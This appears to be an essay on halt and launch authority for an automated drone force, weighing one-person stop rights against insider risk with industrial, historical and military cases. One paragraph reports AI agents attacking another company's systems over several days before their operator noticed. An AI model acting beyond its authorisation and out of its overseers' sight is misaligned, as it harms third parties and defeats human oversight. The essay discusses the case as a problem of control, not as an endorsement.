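Even approvers with separate information can defer to each other. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) shows why, using a mathematical model of juries. When a conviction must be unanimous, a juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the others vote to convict. A juror who has doubts may therefore reason, "If my vote matters, everyone else must have seen signs of guilt, so I'm probably wrong." Some jurors then vote to convict against their own evidence. When many do this, a unanimous verdict is much weaker evidence of guilt than it seems.

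Suppose each of six jurors gets a clue that is right 70% of the time, guilt and innocence are equally likely, and convicting an innocent defendant is as bad as acquitting a guilty one. If everyone votes according to their own clue, a jury that must be unanimous to convict will convict an innocent defendant 0.07% of the time. But in the model's equilibrium, where nobody can do better by changing their own strategy, a juror whose clue points to innocence still votes to convict 65% of the time.

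| Rule for six jurors | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants acquitted |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, everyone follows their own clue | 0.07% | 88% |
| Unanimity, strategic voting | 19% | 49% |
| At least four of six must convict | 7% | 26% |

When jurors vote strategically, a unanimity rule is more likely than a rule requiring four votes to convict the innocent and to acquit the guilty. For a launch, convicting the innocent corresponds to a wrongful attack, and acquitting the guilty corresponds to a failure to attack when necessary.

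Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey tested the model in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000). Volunteers drew balls from a jar they couldn't see into and voted on which of two jars it was. Each draw had a 70% chance of pointing to the right jar. Under unanimity, the model predicts that people whose draw points to innocence will still vote to "convict" 31% of the time in groups of three and 65% in groups of six. The volunteers did so about 36% and 48% of the time, so they did vote strategically, but less than predicted in the larger groups. If everyone whose draw pointed to guilt voted to convict, wrongful convictions would occur about 17% of the time with three people and 7% with six. In the model, the rate rises from 14% with three people to 19% with six. The experiment therefore supports the worry about deference but not the prediction that adding people makes wrongful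 convictions more common.

Launch approvers would also weigh the errors differently. If all six consider a wrongful attack nine times as bad as a missed one, the model's rate of wrongful approvals falls from 19% to 0.4%, but they would block 83% of necessary attacks. Deference is most dangerous when approvers think refusing is about as risky as consenting, as they might in a crisis.

One remedy is for approvers to tell each other what they know before anyone signs. When the volunteers could hold a non-binding poll first, most revealed what they had drawn. Another is to give each approver a separate question, as Betts and Waxman do. An attorney general who must certify that an order is legal can't rely on the defense secretary's certificate that it is genuine. But under their rule only the president has to judge whether the attack is a good idea. Under Blair's version, the defense secretary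 and the legislators would judge this too, and they would need their own sources of information to do so independently.

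## The case for letting any one official stop the force

People who approve a launch can't see what the drones will find later, so supporters of a one-person halt want somebody to be able to correct the approvers' mistakes during the attack. If drones wrongly burn fuel trucks, the drivers' deaths can't be undone. If an officer wrongly pauses the drones, a commander can usually start them again, and the loss is whatever the enemy did in the meantime. On this view, the state should accept a good many needless pauses to prevent one wrongful attack.

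This reasoning also determines how sure an official needs to be. Let p be the official's estimate of the probability that the attack is wrongful, with F and M again standing for the harm from a false halt and from a missed one. Pausing then does less expected harm than waiting if:

p × M > (1 − p) × F, which means p > F / (F + M)

If M is nine times F, the official should pause the drones whenever p is above 10%. Most armies would expect a junior officer to be much surer than that before interrupting a superior's operation. Supporters have to defend the rule knowing that as many as nine out of ten halts could be mistaken if officials call them when only 10% sure.

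Supporters also argue that the first person to see the danger is rarely the most senior. When an attack sets the first truck on fire, the minister who approved it may be in a meeting while a sergeant watches the video. If only the minister can stop the force, the sergeant's warning has to pass through several people, each of whom adds delay and may dismiss it.

The argument is weaker for a stand-down than for a pause, because F would be much larger and the official would need to be much surer.

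### Stop-work authority in industry

American rules for offshore oil and gas provide an industrial example. The federal regulation *Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS)*, published in the eCFR, requires operators to give all workers, including contractors, the authority and responsibility to stop work that creates an imminent risk of death, serious injury or significant environmental harm. Workers must be able to do this without fear of reprisal. Anyone who receives a stop-work call must comply immediately, and the person in charge must make sure that the work stops in a safe and orderly way.

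The operator must name a holder of "ultimate work authority" in advance, and work may resume only when that person determines that there is no imminent danger. The decision must be put in writing as soon as practicable.

Offshore drilling already lets one person stop a job but requires several to start it. The crew's supervisor analyses the hazards of each step and signs the analysis, everyone taking part signs it too, and the person in charge of the facility approves it before work begins. When a job recurs under the same conditions, the rules let the person in charge of the job decide that it doesn't need a new analysis each time. If a drone force flew similar missions every day, its approvers would be tempted to take the same shortcut, and they might end up signing once for a whole campaign.

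Other employers make it easier to stop work or harder to restart it. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Stop Work Authority* (2016), a policy of the agency that runs many American dams, let employees stop a task if they reasonably believed that nobody had properly dealt with a safety risk. At Jefferson Lab, an American physics laboratory, a department or division manager must authorise a restart after a formal stop-work order, and a supervisor monitors the area until then. Toyota's line-stop cord and the powers of Swedish safety representatives are similar arrangements.

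Workers sometimes stop work over minor matters. According to openparliament.ca (2011), a witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the reasons for stop-work calls had ranged from an unseen hazard to someone being unclear about the operation. One call concerned the blowout preventer, the equipment that seals a well in an emergency. Companies lose little by stopping for a confused worker, because explaining the job may take only a few minutes and the oil can still be extracted afterwards.

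The usefulness of the right to stop the force depends heavily on how a restart is approved. If a commander could approve one thirty seconds after a halt, without looking at the video, the halt would achieve almost nothing. Requiring a written decision makes such a hasty approval harder, because it records who judged the attack sound.

### The emergency stop button

Emergency stop buttons on machines have stricter rules, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) sets out in ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015). A single human action must be enough to trigger the stop. The stop overrides all the machine's other operations but must not impair protective functions, such as releasing a trapped person. Designers must make the stop safe enough that the person pressing the button doesn't need to consider its effects.

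It would be hard to build a drone force that met this last requirement. The standard allows a machine to be stopped either by cutting its power at once or by bringing it to a controlled stop and then cutting the power. A drone that lost power at once would fall out of the sky. In a controlled stop, it might break off its attack and circle in a safe area, but no designer could promise that this would be harmless to soldiers who were depending on the drone. The standard doesn't apply to machines for which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk, and these probably include some weapons.

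After somebody presses the button, the machine must stay stopped until a person deliberately resets it. No start command may work before then, and the reset must not itself restart the machine. Suppose a worker's sleeve catches in a machine, and a colleague presses the button, frees the sleeve and releases the button. If the machine then started by itself, it might catch the worker's hand.

For an automated force, the equivalent rule would make cancelling a halt and resuming the attack two separate decisions. Separating them makes sense because the vehicles may have moved during the pause, or an ambulance may have arrived. The rule would also forbid a ten-minute pause after which the drones resumed attacking automatically.

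ISO forbids designers to use an emergency stop as a substitute for other safeguards. Similarly, a state couldn't excuse careless launch approvals just because any official can stop the force later.

### Carrier decks and firing ranges

The best-known military example comes from aircraft carriers. For *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) watched flight operations aboard two American carriers under four captains. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on the deck had the authority, and in the proper circumstances the duty, to suspend flight operations immediately without asking a superior. Events on the deck can happen too fast for an appeal up the chain of command. Officers might review or criticise the decision afterwards, but they didn't penalise a sailor for being wrong and often publicly congratulated one who was right.

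This shows that a strict hierarchy can give its lowest members the right to stop an operation without losing discipline. Rochlin and colleagues had expected the ship to run on formal orders but found that crews conducted flight operations almost as equals.

The carrier's safety record is harder to credit to the sailors' right to suspend operations. In April 1987, the *Enterprise* made its 250,000th landing with arresting cables, which catch an aircraft as it touches down. Its crews had set the machinery behind the cables about a million times, with no recorded error that led to the loss of an aircraft. But as many as a dozen people could be checking the settings over shared radio channels, and many knew each other's jobs. Their checks probably prevented most errors before anyone had to stop anything. The article also doesn't report how often sailors suspended operations or how often they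 were wrong to do so.

Firing ranges commonly have a similar rule. Anyone who sees a danger may call a cease-fire, everybody stops shooting, and the person in charge of the range decides when to resume.

Both rules protect the force's own people, and they apply mostly in peacetime. A needless cease-fire on a range loses only a few minutes of training, because no one is shooting back. Rochlin and colleagues observed carriers training and deploying in peacetime, and noted that the balance between safety and effectiveness shifts in war. The officer watching the fuel trucks would also be questioning whether the mission should go ahead, which a sailor who stops flight operations to save a colleague from a propeller is not doing. Abort calls in air strikes are closer to the officer's case, since they stop an attack.

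### Whether people use the right

In *Study*, Ragain, Ragain and colleagues (2011) surveyed more than 2,600 employees in 14 countries, about two thirds of them in oil and gas services. The employees reported seeing about three unsafe acts a week and intervening in 39% of them. They intervened in 62% of the acts they recorded under their company's observation programme. About four in five interventions changed the other person's behaviour immediately.

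Almost all of the employees had permission to intervene. In the same survey, 97% said that their company had a policy allowing them to stop unsafe work, according to EHS Today's *A Study of Safety Intervention* (2011). About a quarter said that when they chose not to intervene, it was usually because the other person would become defensive or angry, and a fifth said it was because intervening would make no difference. These figures are self-reported, and the firm that ran the survey sells training, so it had an interest in finding a problem that training could solve.

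In the earlier example, each of the 20 officials would catch 30% of wrongful attacks. An official who noticed half of all wrongful attacks, and acted on 39% of those, would catch about 20%. Twenty such officials, acting independently, would still miss only about 1.3% of wrongful attacks, compared with 0.08% in the earlier example. A large group can therefore stop nearly all wrongful attacks even if most officials who notice one stay silent, provided that one person's silence doesn't cause another's.

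In *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?*, Havinga, Bancroft and Rae (2021) found that repair crews at a water company stopped work routinely. During the three-month study, one of the researchers rode along with six crews, ten operators in all. On more than half the days observed, a crew stopped at least one job, usually by handing it over to another crew. The operators did this because the other crew had better tools or more people, or because the job would outlast their shift, and they didn't think of it as a safety decision. Nobody made them justify it. One operator said that "stopping when you don't feel safe is actually how we do things".

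Written procedures rarely led crews to stop. The researcher saw this happen only once, when a job turned out to be beside a railway and the checklist required a railway observer. Crews thought nobody could follow other items on their checklists, so handing the job over would have achieved nothing. They were also more reluctant to stop if customers had no water, if stopping would leave a dangerous hole in the road, or if no other crew was available for an urgent job.

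The survey is probably a better guide to an officer who wants to halt an attack. Water crews mostly stopped their own work, while the officer would be stopping somebody else's and might face an angry commander. The water company's example suggests that calling a pause would seem less like defying the commander if the officer could hand a doubtful target to a second team that would check it within minutes. That would work less well if soldiers on the ground were waiting for the drones' help, since they would be in the same position as the customers without water.

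After ten focus groups with liquefied gas workers, Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018) similarly concluded in *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done* that whether people stop unsafe work depends on their circumstances as well as their willingness, so training them to be assertive may not be enough. Havinga and colleagues note that some aircrew courses made people more willing to challenge superiors in exercises, but researchers have not found that such programmes as a whole improve safety.

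Stop-work policies often impose a duty to stop as well as a right, so an employer can blame a worker who failed to stop the job before an accident. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Macondo Investigation Report Volume 4* (2016) devotes a section to how the offshore rule affects workers' liability. If 20 junior officers had a duty to halt wrongful attacks, a government could blame them for a massacre that a minister had approved. Officers who feared this might call more false halts to protect themselves.

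### When more people share the responsibility

The trade magazine Safety+Health gives the "bystander effect" as another reason workers stay silent. People who witness an emergency together are each less likely to act than someone who witnesses it alone. One cause is diffusion of responsibility, in which each person feels less obliged to act because others could.

The psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané tested this in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). Students sat in separate rooms and talked over an intercom. One speaker, actually a recording, seemed to have a seizure. Some students believed they were the only listener, while others believed one or four more people could hear. The second column below shows how many went for help before the seizure ended. The last column gives the chance, calculated from those figures, that at least one person in a group of that size would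 go if each decided independently.

| Other listeners, as the student believed | Students who went for help | Chance that at least one person in such a group goes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 85% |
| One | 62% | 86% |
| Four | 31% | 84% |

On these figures, adding witnesses barely changed the chance of help, because each person's reluctance cancelled out the benefit of greater numbers. If the same held for the 20 officials, the group would still miss about 70% of wrongful attacks, the same as one official alone. That is an extreme extrapolation from a small experiment with untrained students.

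A group can even do worse than one person. In another experiment from 1968, Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported it. When three students sat together, somebody reported it in only three of eight groups. If each student had independently had the same 75% chance of reporting it, at least one would have done so in about 98% of groups. The students could see each other, and each may have taken the others' calm as a sign that nothing was wrong. Officers at a row of screens would be in much the same position.

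Unlike these students, officials would have training and a formal duty. A state could also make one named officer responsible for watching each attack, while still letting everyone else stop it. That officer would then be more like the student who thought nobody else was listening.

Diffusion of responsibility should make honest officials less likely to order a mistaken halt, as well as a rightful one. But it wouldn't restrain an official who had taken a bribe. Giving more officials the authority to stop the force could therefore add potential traitors without making a rightful halt much more likely.

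### What the holder can see

An official can only halt a mistake they know about. On 20 April 2010, oil and gas flowed unnoticed into the Macondo well beneath the rig Deepwater Horizon, in the Gulf of Mexico. The resulting explosion and fire killed 11 people and injured 17, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016). The U.S. Department of the Interior's *Gulf Coast Oil Spill Investigation Report* put the spill at an estimated 4.9 million barrels.

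Before the Gulf oil spill, BP, Transocean and Halliburton each had a stop-work programme that gave workers the right to halt operations, according to conclusions from the federal investigation reproduced in leiss.ca's *Gulf Oil Spill Reports* (2011). Transocean's policy obliged every employee to interrupt an operation to prevent an incident, and the investigators found several reasons why someone on the crew could have done so, as Petroleum News reported. The Journalist's Resource quotes their finding that the crew's failure to stop work after "multiple hazards and warnings" contributed to the disaster.

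But the investigators found no evidence that the crew knew about the multiple anomalies, or that BP had told Transocean's crew about the continuing risks. These findings are consistent if different people saw different signs and nobody put them together. The Chemical Safety Board later found that the crew did what made sense to them at the time, according to the safety magazine ISHN.

The federal rule on stop-work authority dates from 2013, three years after the explosion. Legal protection might have made a worker on the rig bolder, but workers still would not have known what the others had seen. In an automated force, an analyst might likewise know that the target list is old, an engineer might know that the software confuses trucks with launchers, and an officer might see a vehicle burn oddly. Without knowing what the others know, each might think the problem too small to justify a halt.

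An organisation that runs an automated system may not know what the system is doing. From 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI identified its agents as the likely source on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, according to its August technical report. An employee who could stop the agents would have had no reason to do so unless they knew or suspected what the agents were doing. A commander whose drones go beyond their orders could face the same problem, especially if the drones are out of contact, although OpenAI's agents were not an armed force carrying out an approved mission.

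ISO deals with part of this problem by requiring designers to decide which machinery each button stops. They have to consider how much of the machine a person at the button can see and whether that person could recognise a danger by sight, sound or smell.

The earlier calculations assumed that all 20 officials could see every attack. Suppose instead that they divide 200 drones among themselves, so that each watches ten. If a drone attacks fuel trucks, only one official can notice, and the chance of missing the attack is 70%, no matter how many others have the right to halt it. If each official can still pause the whole force, the chance of a false halt over 30 days remains 45%. The other 19 officials therefore add to the risk of a false halt without making the attack more likely to be noticed. To get more protection from the rule, the state would have to let several people see each attack,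 as the Navy does with its shared radio channels.

### Where the industrial comparison weakens

A worker who stops an assembly line for no reason costs the company money, but outsiders rarely gain enough from a stoppage to arrange one. In war, the enemy gains from every minute that the drones do nothing, and may be able to cause a halt without bribing anyone. If officials call a pause whenever they are more than 10% sure that an attack is wrongful, the enemy can paint its missile launchers to look like fuel trucks or ambulances so that honest officials pause the attack.

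Protection from reprisal encourages an honest worker to speak up, but it would also protect a bribed officer who halted the force at the decisive moment and claimed to have seen civilians. The Navy's practice of reviewing a sailor's decision afterwards would help only if the reviewers could tell treachery from a mistake.

Above all, an enemy can make a needless pause more harmful. If it has prepared an attack for the minutes when the drones are idle, F may be as large as M, and an official should then be at least 50% sure before stopping them. If F is nine times M, the threshold is 90%. The officer watching the trucks burn may be unable to tell which threshold applies.

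## The case for guarding the stop order against a single insider

The main argument against letting any one official halt an automated force is that an enemy could disable the force by bribing or coercing a single person. An enemy facing two hundred drones can try to shoot them down, but that takes air defences and ammunition and may fail. If any one of 20 officials can halt the drones, the enemy can instead look for one who has gambling debts or a brother in one of its prisons. It would then have that official halt the force during its own attack, when an idle force helps it most.

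The enemy could bribe or blackmail the official who can order a stop, deceive a loyal one, or get its own candidate into the job. A traitor can probably use the power only once, because the halt is likely to prompt an investigation and a commander may soon reverse it. But one halt may be enough if the enemy's missile launchers need 40 minutes to fire and drive away.

A state that requires several people to approve a launch has already accepted that one of them might be disloyal. Critics ask why it should then trust each of them to order a stop alone. A traitor could time a needless pause to do serious harm, so the usual answer that such a pause does little harm fails in that case.

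### Norway in April 1940

German ships entered Norwegian waters in the early hours of 9 April 1940. At Oscarsborg, a fortress on the fjord below Oslo, the commander decided on his own to open fire and sank the leading warship. This gave the king and the government several hours to order a mobilisation and leave the capital. But under the plan for a partial mobilisation, troops were called up by post, which would take days. The defence minister was new to his job, the commanding general at first refused to take the alarm seriously, and many officers received no orders at all.

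That evening Vidkun Quisling, a former defence minister who led a small fascist party, announced on Oslo radio that he had taken over the government. In the printed text of his speech, *Den nasjonale regjering har overtatt makten* (Quisling, 1940), he condemned the old government for mobilising, called further resistance a criminal destruction of life and property, and told all officers that they must obey only his government or face the gravest personal consequences. *Norwegian Cabinet*, a wire report in New Zealand's Papers Past newspaper archive, also mentions the warning about criminal destruction. The printed speech contains no order to stop the mobilisation, though later accounts often say he gave one. An officer who accepted Quisling's claim to govern would still have concluded that his orders to mobilise no longer counted.

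Quisling held no office that morning, so he was not yet an insider, but an enemy could make him one. He had met Hitler in Berlin in December 1939. According to a plan read at the Nuremberg trials and reproduced by PHDN, a French history site, trained men would seize important centres in Oslo and the new government would summon the German fleet. Quisling expected his contacts in the army to approve of the coup and the king to accept it once it had happened.

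Historians disagree about how much of this reached the final invasion plan. Magne Skodvin, who shaped the Norwegian account of 1940, held that a few Nazi officials set up the coup themselves and presented it to Hitler as an accomplished fact. Borgersrud (2014), in *9 April revised*, argues that Hitler may have planned for the coup. He cites the German commander in Norway, who testified in 1945 that Hitler's envoy was supposed to get the king to recognise a Quisling government once the Germans had arrested the ministers. If the testimony is right, then without the guns at Oscarsborg the captive king might himself have given the order to stop fighting, which would have been more dangerous than a usurper's radio speech.

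As it was, the king was free and refused to appoint Quisling. Quisling had the Oslo transmitter, but The China Mail (1940) reported that radio stations at Bodø and Tromsø told people to ignore the Oslo station. On 13 April the king, in hiding with the lawful government, appealed to Norwegians to do everything they could to save the country's freedom. In *Opprop til det norske folk april 1940* (Haakon VII, 1940), he added that he couldn't reveal where he and the government were.

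Quisling's government lasted six days and failed to end the resistance. Borgersrud writes that it provoked more. The historian Jacob Worm-Müller went further a year later in a broadcast from London, *Riksrådsforhandlingene I* (Worm-Müller, 1941). He claimed that Quisling had cleared up the confusion of 9 April and roused the people to fight the Germans. This was wartime propaganda, but Norwegian forces did fight on for two months with British, French and Polish help.

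Officers with real authority may have done more damage than Quisling's speech. At Heistadmoen, west of Oslo, a regimental commander thought resistance was hopeless and turned away Thor Hannevig, a businessman who had reported for duty. According to Corporal Frisk's *9 April 1940 reclaiming the initiative* (2017), a post on a military blog, Hannevig took weapons from army depots without permission and sent out a new mobilisation order through the local police. By mid-April he had assembled and trained 150 to 300 men.

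Nothing in that account suggests that the regimental commander was a traitor. He had despaired, and he had the authority to send willing soldiers away. Vetting officials for disloyalty would not catch someone like him, although he could help an enemy nearly as much as a bribed official could.

### Orders that officers must disbelieve

On 10 June 1949, exactly nine years after Norway's remaining mainland forces capitulated, a royal resolution set out what officers should do if Norway was attacked again. Its title was *Direktiver for militære befalingsmenn og militære sjefer ved væpnet angrep på Norge* (directives for officers and commanders in the event of an armed attack on Norway). Military offices displayed it so widely that people called it "the poster on the wall".

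Under the directives, an attack in a commander's area triggers mobilisation there, which the commander must carry out as fast as possible. If the king or government can't act, an attack anywhere in Norway triggers mobilisation of the whole country. Nobody can recall a mobilisation order until everyone has reported to their mustering point, and officers must treat any earlier cancellation as false, even one in the king's name. If the enemy has captured the king or government or put them out of action, officers must keep resisting, regardless of what those leaders order.

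The directives nearly reverse stop-work authority. One commander can begin mobilising, but not even the king can call it off halfway. They also make the king less valuable as a prisoner, because his captors can't use him to stop the mobilisation or the fighting.

The restriction is narrower than it sounds, because a government that mobilised by mistake can still send the soldiers home after they muster. The rule on resistance overrides the king and government only when they are captive or incapacitated, so a free government can still order a ceasefire.

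Sweden published a similar rule in the 2024 edition of *In case of crisis or war*, a brochure that the Swedish Civil Contingencies Agency sent to every household. It says that Sweden will never surrender if attacked and that "any suggestion to the contrary is false". A 1943 edition contained a version of this warning. The brochure is a public warning with no command procedure behind it, so it can't settle what a general should do with an authentic order from the prime minister. But an enemy who reads it learns that capturing the prime minister may not end the fighting.

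An automated force could copy the Norwegian limits. It might reject any halt by a single official in the first half hour of an invasion, or any halt by an official the enemy has captured. The second rule would be harder to apply. A Norwegian sergeant could judge from the radio, rumours and common sense whether the king was a prisoner. With drones, somebody would have to enter the report of a capture, and that person could block a lawful halt by falsely reporting that the minister had been captured.

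The bigger difference is that Norway wrote its rule for mobilisation, and a mistaken mobilisation is usually reversible. In 1989, a clerical error sent about a hundred Norwegian officers secret orders to mobilise, some of them near the Soviet border. Papers Past's *War order an error* quotes a colonel at Norway's Defence Command who didn't know how many the military had reached and stopped, or how many had already reported for action. An officer who took the poster literally might have dismissed the call telling him to stay home. He would probably just have made a wasted journey, although an unexplained call-up could also have alarmed the Soviet Union. With an attacking drone force, waiting until everyone has mustered would mean waiting until the drones had reached their targets.

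### An admiral, a satellite company and a software supplier

In 2014, an insider commanded Ukraine's navy for one day. On 1 March, while Russian troops were taking over Crimea, the acting president appointed Rear Admiral Denys Berezovsky to command the navy. On 2 March, Berezovsky swore allegiance on camera to Crimea's pro-Russian authorities. The Ukrainian government dismissed him, opened a treason case and appointed Serhiy Hayduk in his place. On 3 March, both men spoke to officers at the naval headquarters in Sevastopol, and Berezovsky failed to win them over.

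Berezovsky's defection probably didn't decide the outcome, since Russia had far more troops in Crimea and seized most of the Ukrainian ships there within weeks. Many Ukrainian sailors also changed sides later. Still, the episode shows how quickly a state can put the wrong person in charge during a crisis, when it has little time to check anyone. The officers in Sevastopol could listen to two admirals and decide whom to follow. If Berezovsky alone could have halted a fleet of drones, they would have stopped as soon as he gave the order, before Kyiv could remove him.

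People outside the government can have the same power without being granted it. In 2022 Ukrainian troops relied on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, for communications and for flying drones. Reuters reported in *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service as Ukraine retook territory from Russia* (2025) that Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, had told an engineer to cut coverage in areas that included part of the Kherson region during a Ukrainian counteroffensive. According to its sources, surveillance drones lost their connection, artillery units had trouble aiming, and an attempt to surround a Russian position failed. SpaceX called the report inaccurate, and the account of Musk's order rests on unnamed sources, but if it is right, one man who held no Ukrainian office stopped part of a Ukrainian operation.

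The Pentagon raised a similar fear about a software supplier in 2026. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, refused to drop contract limits on using it for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. Government lawyers argued that Anthropic might disable its model or change its behaviour during a military operation if it believed that someone had crossed those limits. Anthropic denied having a remote kill switch or any way to log into military systems and interfere. Neither side claimed that Anthropic had stopped an operation. The White House memorandum of June 2026 addresses the same fear.

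These cases mean that a k-of-n rule's official list of people who can order a halt may be too short. A state might require two of 20 officers to sign a halt and still depend on a satellite operator who can single-handedly cut the drones' communications. If the drones stop when they lose contact, that operator can halt all of them without a second person's approval. Supporters of easy halts should worry about this too, because such a person may never have seen the target and may not answer to the minister.

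### The liberum veto

Outsiders exploited a one-person veto in Poland's parliament, the Sejm, for more than a century. Under the liberum veto, any deputy could end a session by objecting, which also cancelled everything the session had passed. Władysław Siciński set the precedent in 1652 when he objected to extending that year's session. Polish magnates and foreign courts later paid deputies to break up sessions. Only one Sejm completed its business under King Augustus III, who reigned from 1733 to 1763.

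Bribing a deputy cost Poland's neighbours much less than fighting a Polish army, and the veto helped keep that army small. The Sejm had set its size at 24,000 men in 1717, and any deputy could block the new taxes needed to enlarge it. In 1720 Russia and Prussia, seeing that the veto weakened their rival, agreed to protect it along with the Polish nobility's other "liberties". Poland did not abolish the veto until May 1791. Its neighbours had taken a large part of the country in 1772, and they divided the rest in 1793 and 1795.

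A deputy who broke up a session was exercising a legal right, so his opponents couldn't easily punish him without attacking the right itself. A ban on reprisals for mistaken halts would similarly protect a bribed officer.

Poland is a weak guide to the size of the danger, however. A broken session could delay laws for two years, while a commander might reverse a pause in minutes. Polish nobles used many vetoes in quarrels with each other, and the country had other weaknesses that would have attracted its neighbours anyway. The Sejm could also avoid the veto by meeting as a "confederation", an emergency league of nobles that could decide by majority. But many nobles resisted abolishing the veto because they regarded it as their defence against a tyrannical king. Officials given a one-person halt to restrain a reckless leader might defend it for the same reason, even after an enemy had begun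 to exploit it.

### More guards, more possible traitors

Adding more officials, the obvious protection against one bad official, can fail. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear accidents, explained why in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). Extra guards at a nuclear site make it harder for outsiders to break in, but each guard is also another person who might help the thieves. Guards may also become careless because they expect their colleagues to notice trouble, and managers may take bigger risks because they feel well protected.

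The murder of Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi illustrates the danger. On 31 October 1984, two bodyguards whom the state trusted to protect her used their access to shoot her. Both were Sikhs, and months earlier she had sent the army into the Golden Temple, the holiest Sikh shrine.

For halt authority, the effect of adding people depends on whether the state lengthens the list of officials or requires more signatures. Suppose that each official independently has a 1% chance of secretly working for the enemy. This figure is invented, but it shows how the two changes interact:

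| Officials on the list | At least one traitor | At least two | At least three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 20 | 18% | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 26% | 7.9% |

With 20 officials on the list, requiring a second signature cuts the chance that traitors can halt the force by themselves from 18% to 1.7%. But a state that also adds names to the list may end up no safer, because two signatures from a list of 100 give less protection than one from a list of 20.

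The calculation is too optimistic if traitors recruit each other or share a grievance, as Gandhi's killers did. A bribed colonel may also get a signature from a loyal friend who trusts him. A second signature therefore protects best when the two officials work in different places and report to different superiors, although getting it then takes longer.

Sagan's argument has a limit of its own, because an enemy has to approach people in order to recruit them and some will report it. Let a be the chance that an official accepts an approach, and d the chance that the official reports it. The rest refuse and keep quiet. If the enemy tries officials one after another from a long list, the chance of recruiting k of them before anyone reports an approach is:

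P(k recruits before a report) = (a / (a + d))^k

If 5% of the officials approached accept and 50% report the approach, the enemy has a 9% chance of recruiting one official undetected and a 0.8% chance of recruiting two. Beyond a certain point, a longer list of officials barely helps this enemy, because somebody will probably report an approach before the enemy gets far down the list. A longer list helps much more if the enemy can tell in advance who is in debt or open to blackmail. How useful Sagan's warning is for halt authority therefore depends partly on how much the enemy knows about the officials, which the state can limit by keeping their names secret.

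The stop order can be guarded against a single insider without making a halt impossible. Requiring a second signature does this, and it also makes mistaken halts ordered in good faith much rarer, as the earlier example showed. Other designs let one person order a halt but allow colleagues to cancel it, as American missile crews can when a single crew tries to stop a launch.

### When the order to stop is genuine

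Soldiers who learn to distrust orders to stop may also disobey a lawful one. The Japanese army sent Lieutenant Hiroo Onoda to the Philippine island of Lubang in 1944 with instructions never to surrender. His memoir, *No Surrender* (1974), describes how he and his companions examined leaflets announcing the end of the war and decided they were an enemy trick. One leaflet carried a surrender order from the Japanese general commanding in the Philippines. The group kept fighting and killed about 30 islanders over the years. Onoda gave up only in March 1974, when his former commander flew to Lubang and read him an order to stop fighting.

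Other Japanese officers knew that the order to surrender was genuine and still wouldn't accept it. On the night of 14 August 1945, a group led by Major Kenji Hatanaka occupied the imperial palace and searched for the recording of the emperor's surrender speech to prevent its broadcast. They believed that disloyal advisers had misled the emperor, and they saw themselves as protecting the country from insiders who wanted to halt its forces. They killed the general commanding the palace guards but never found the recording, which aired at noon the next day.

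Japan's leaders worried that their forces overseas might not believe the surrender order, so they sent imperial princes to the main commands there to deliver it in person. Most of the armed forces obeyed, but the princes' trips took days, and automated weapons might finish attacking the wrong vehicles in minutes. If the software in drones rejected a lawful order to halt, the arrival of a familiar commander wouldn't change that. Somebody would need another way to stop them, and an insider could try to use that as well.

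Requiring several signatures for a halt can also protect the most dangerous insider, a leader who turns the force on his own country. He might bribe or dismiss enough officials to keep the rest from gathering the required signatures. Onlookers who saw drones firing on a crowd would then know what was happening but have no power to stop it. If any one official could order the halt, he would have to control everyone on the list, which is much harder than controlling most of them. Giving twenty officials that power gives a foreign enemy twenty chances to find a traitor, but it also gives the country twenty chances to find someone who will defy the leader.

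Norway's directives avoid part of this conflict because they apply only after an armed attack on Norwegian territory. A state could likewise make halts hard while it is repelling an invasion and leave them easy when it sends drones abroad or uses them at home. But a leader who wanted to make halts hard would then have a reason to falsely announce an invasion. Someone else would have to confirm the attack, as with the emergency exceptions to launch rules. The confirmation would have to come quickly, because until then anyone on the list could still order the drones to stop, and the enemy could win in the meantime.

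## Letting several people overrule one halt: the Minuteman missile force

In the American Minuteman force, any one crew can hold up a nuclear launch, and any two crews can launch despite the hold. A rogue crew therefore has trouble firing the missiles by itself, and a disloyal crew can't stop loyal ones from firing.

Minuteman missiles sit in unstaffed underground silos. Each squadron has 50 missiles and five underground launch centres. Two officers in each centre look after ten missiles, but they can send a launch vote to any number of missiles in their squadron, according to Twentieth Air Force's *Mighty Ninety demonstrates weapon system reliability* (2016). The system is still in use, and Stars and Stripes (2025) reported that crews demonstrated the launch procedure to journalists in February 2025.

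### Votes, inhibits and overrides

When the president's coded order arrives, the two officers in a launch centre check that it is authentic and take their keys from a locked safe. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes a preserved centre where the two launch switches are 12 feet apart, so one person can't turn both at once. When the officers turn their keys together, their crew casts one vote. The missiles launch when a second vote arrives from another crew or an airborne command post.

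A crew that believes another crew's vote is unauthorised can send an inhibit command, which makes the missiles hold. If the order was genuine and the inhibiting crew is disloyal or confused, other crews can override the inhibit command. *The myth of the big red button*, an article by Wiese from the Air Force's press office, confirms that several launch centres can do this. They override it by turning their keys, as the order already requires, so they don't need to hold a meeting first.

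The controls made it much easier to stop a launch than to start one. University of Arkansas Press' *Appendix 10.1 Launch Control Equipment Building and Launch Control Center Walk-Through Description* (2016) describes a launch centre from about 1968. The launch switch needed a key, which the crew kept in a container that opened only with both officers' combinations. The inhibit switch was on the same panel under a plastic cover, which crews normally left open so they could reach the switch instantly.

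Two of the five crews can override an inhibit. Because a launch needs only two votes, it fails only if at least four crews withhold theirs. If each crew independently had a 10% chance of wrongly refusing a genuine order, the launch would fail about 0.05% of the time, compared with 41% if all five had to agree.

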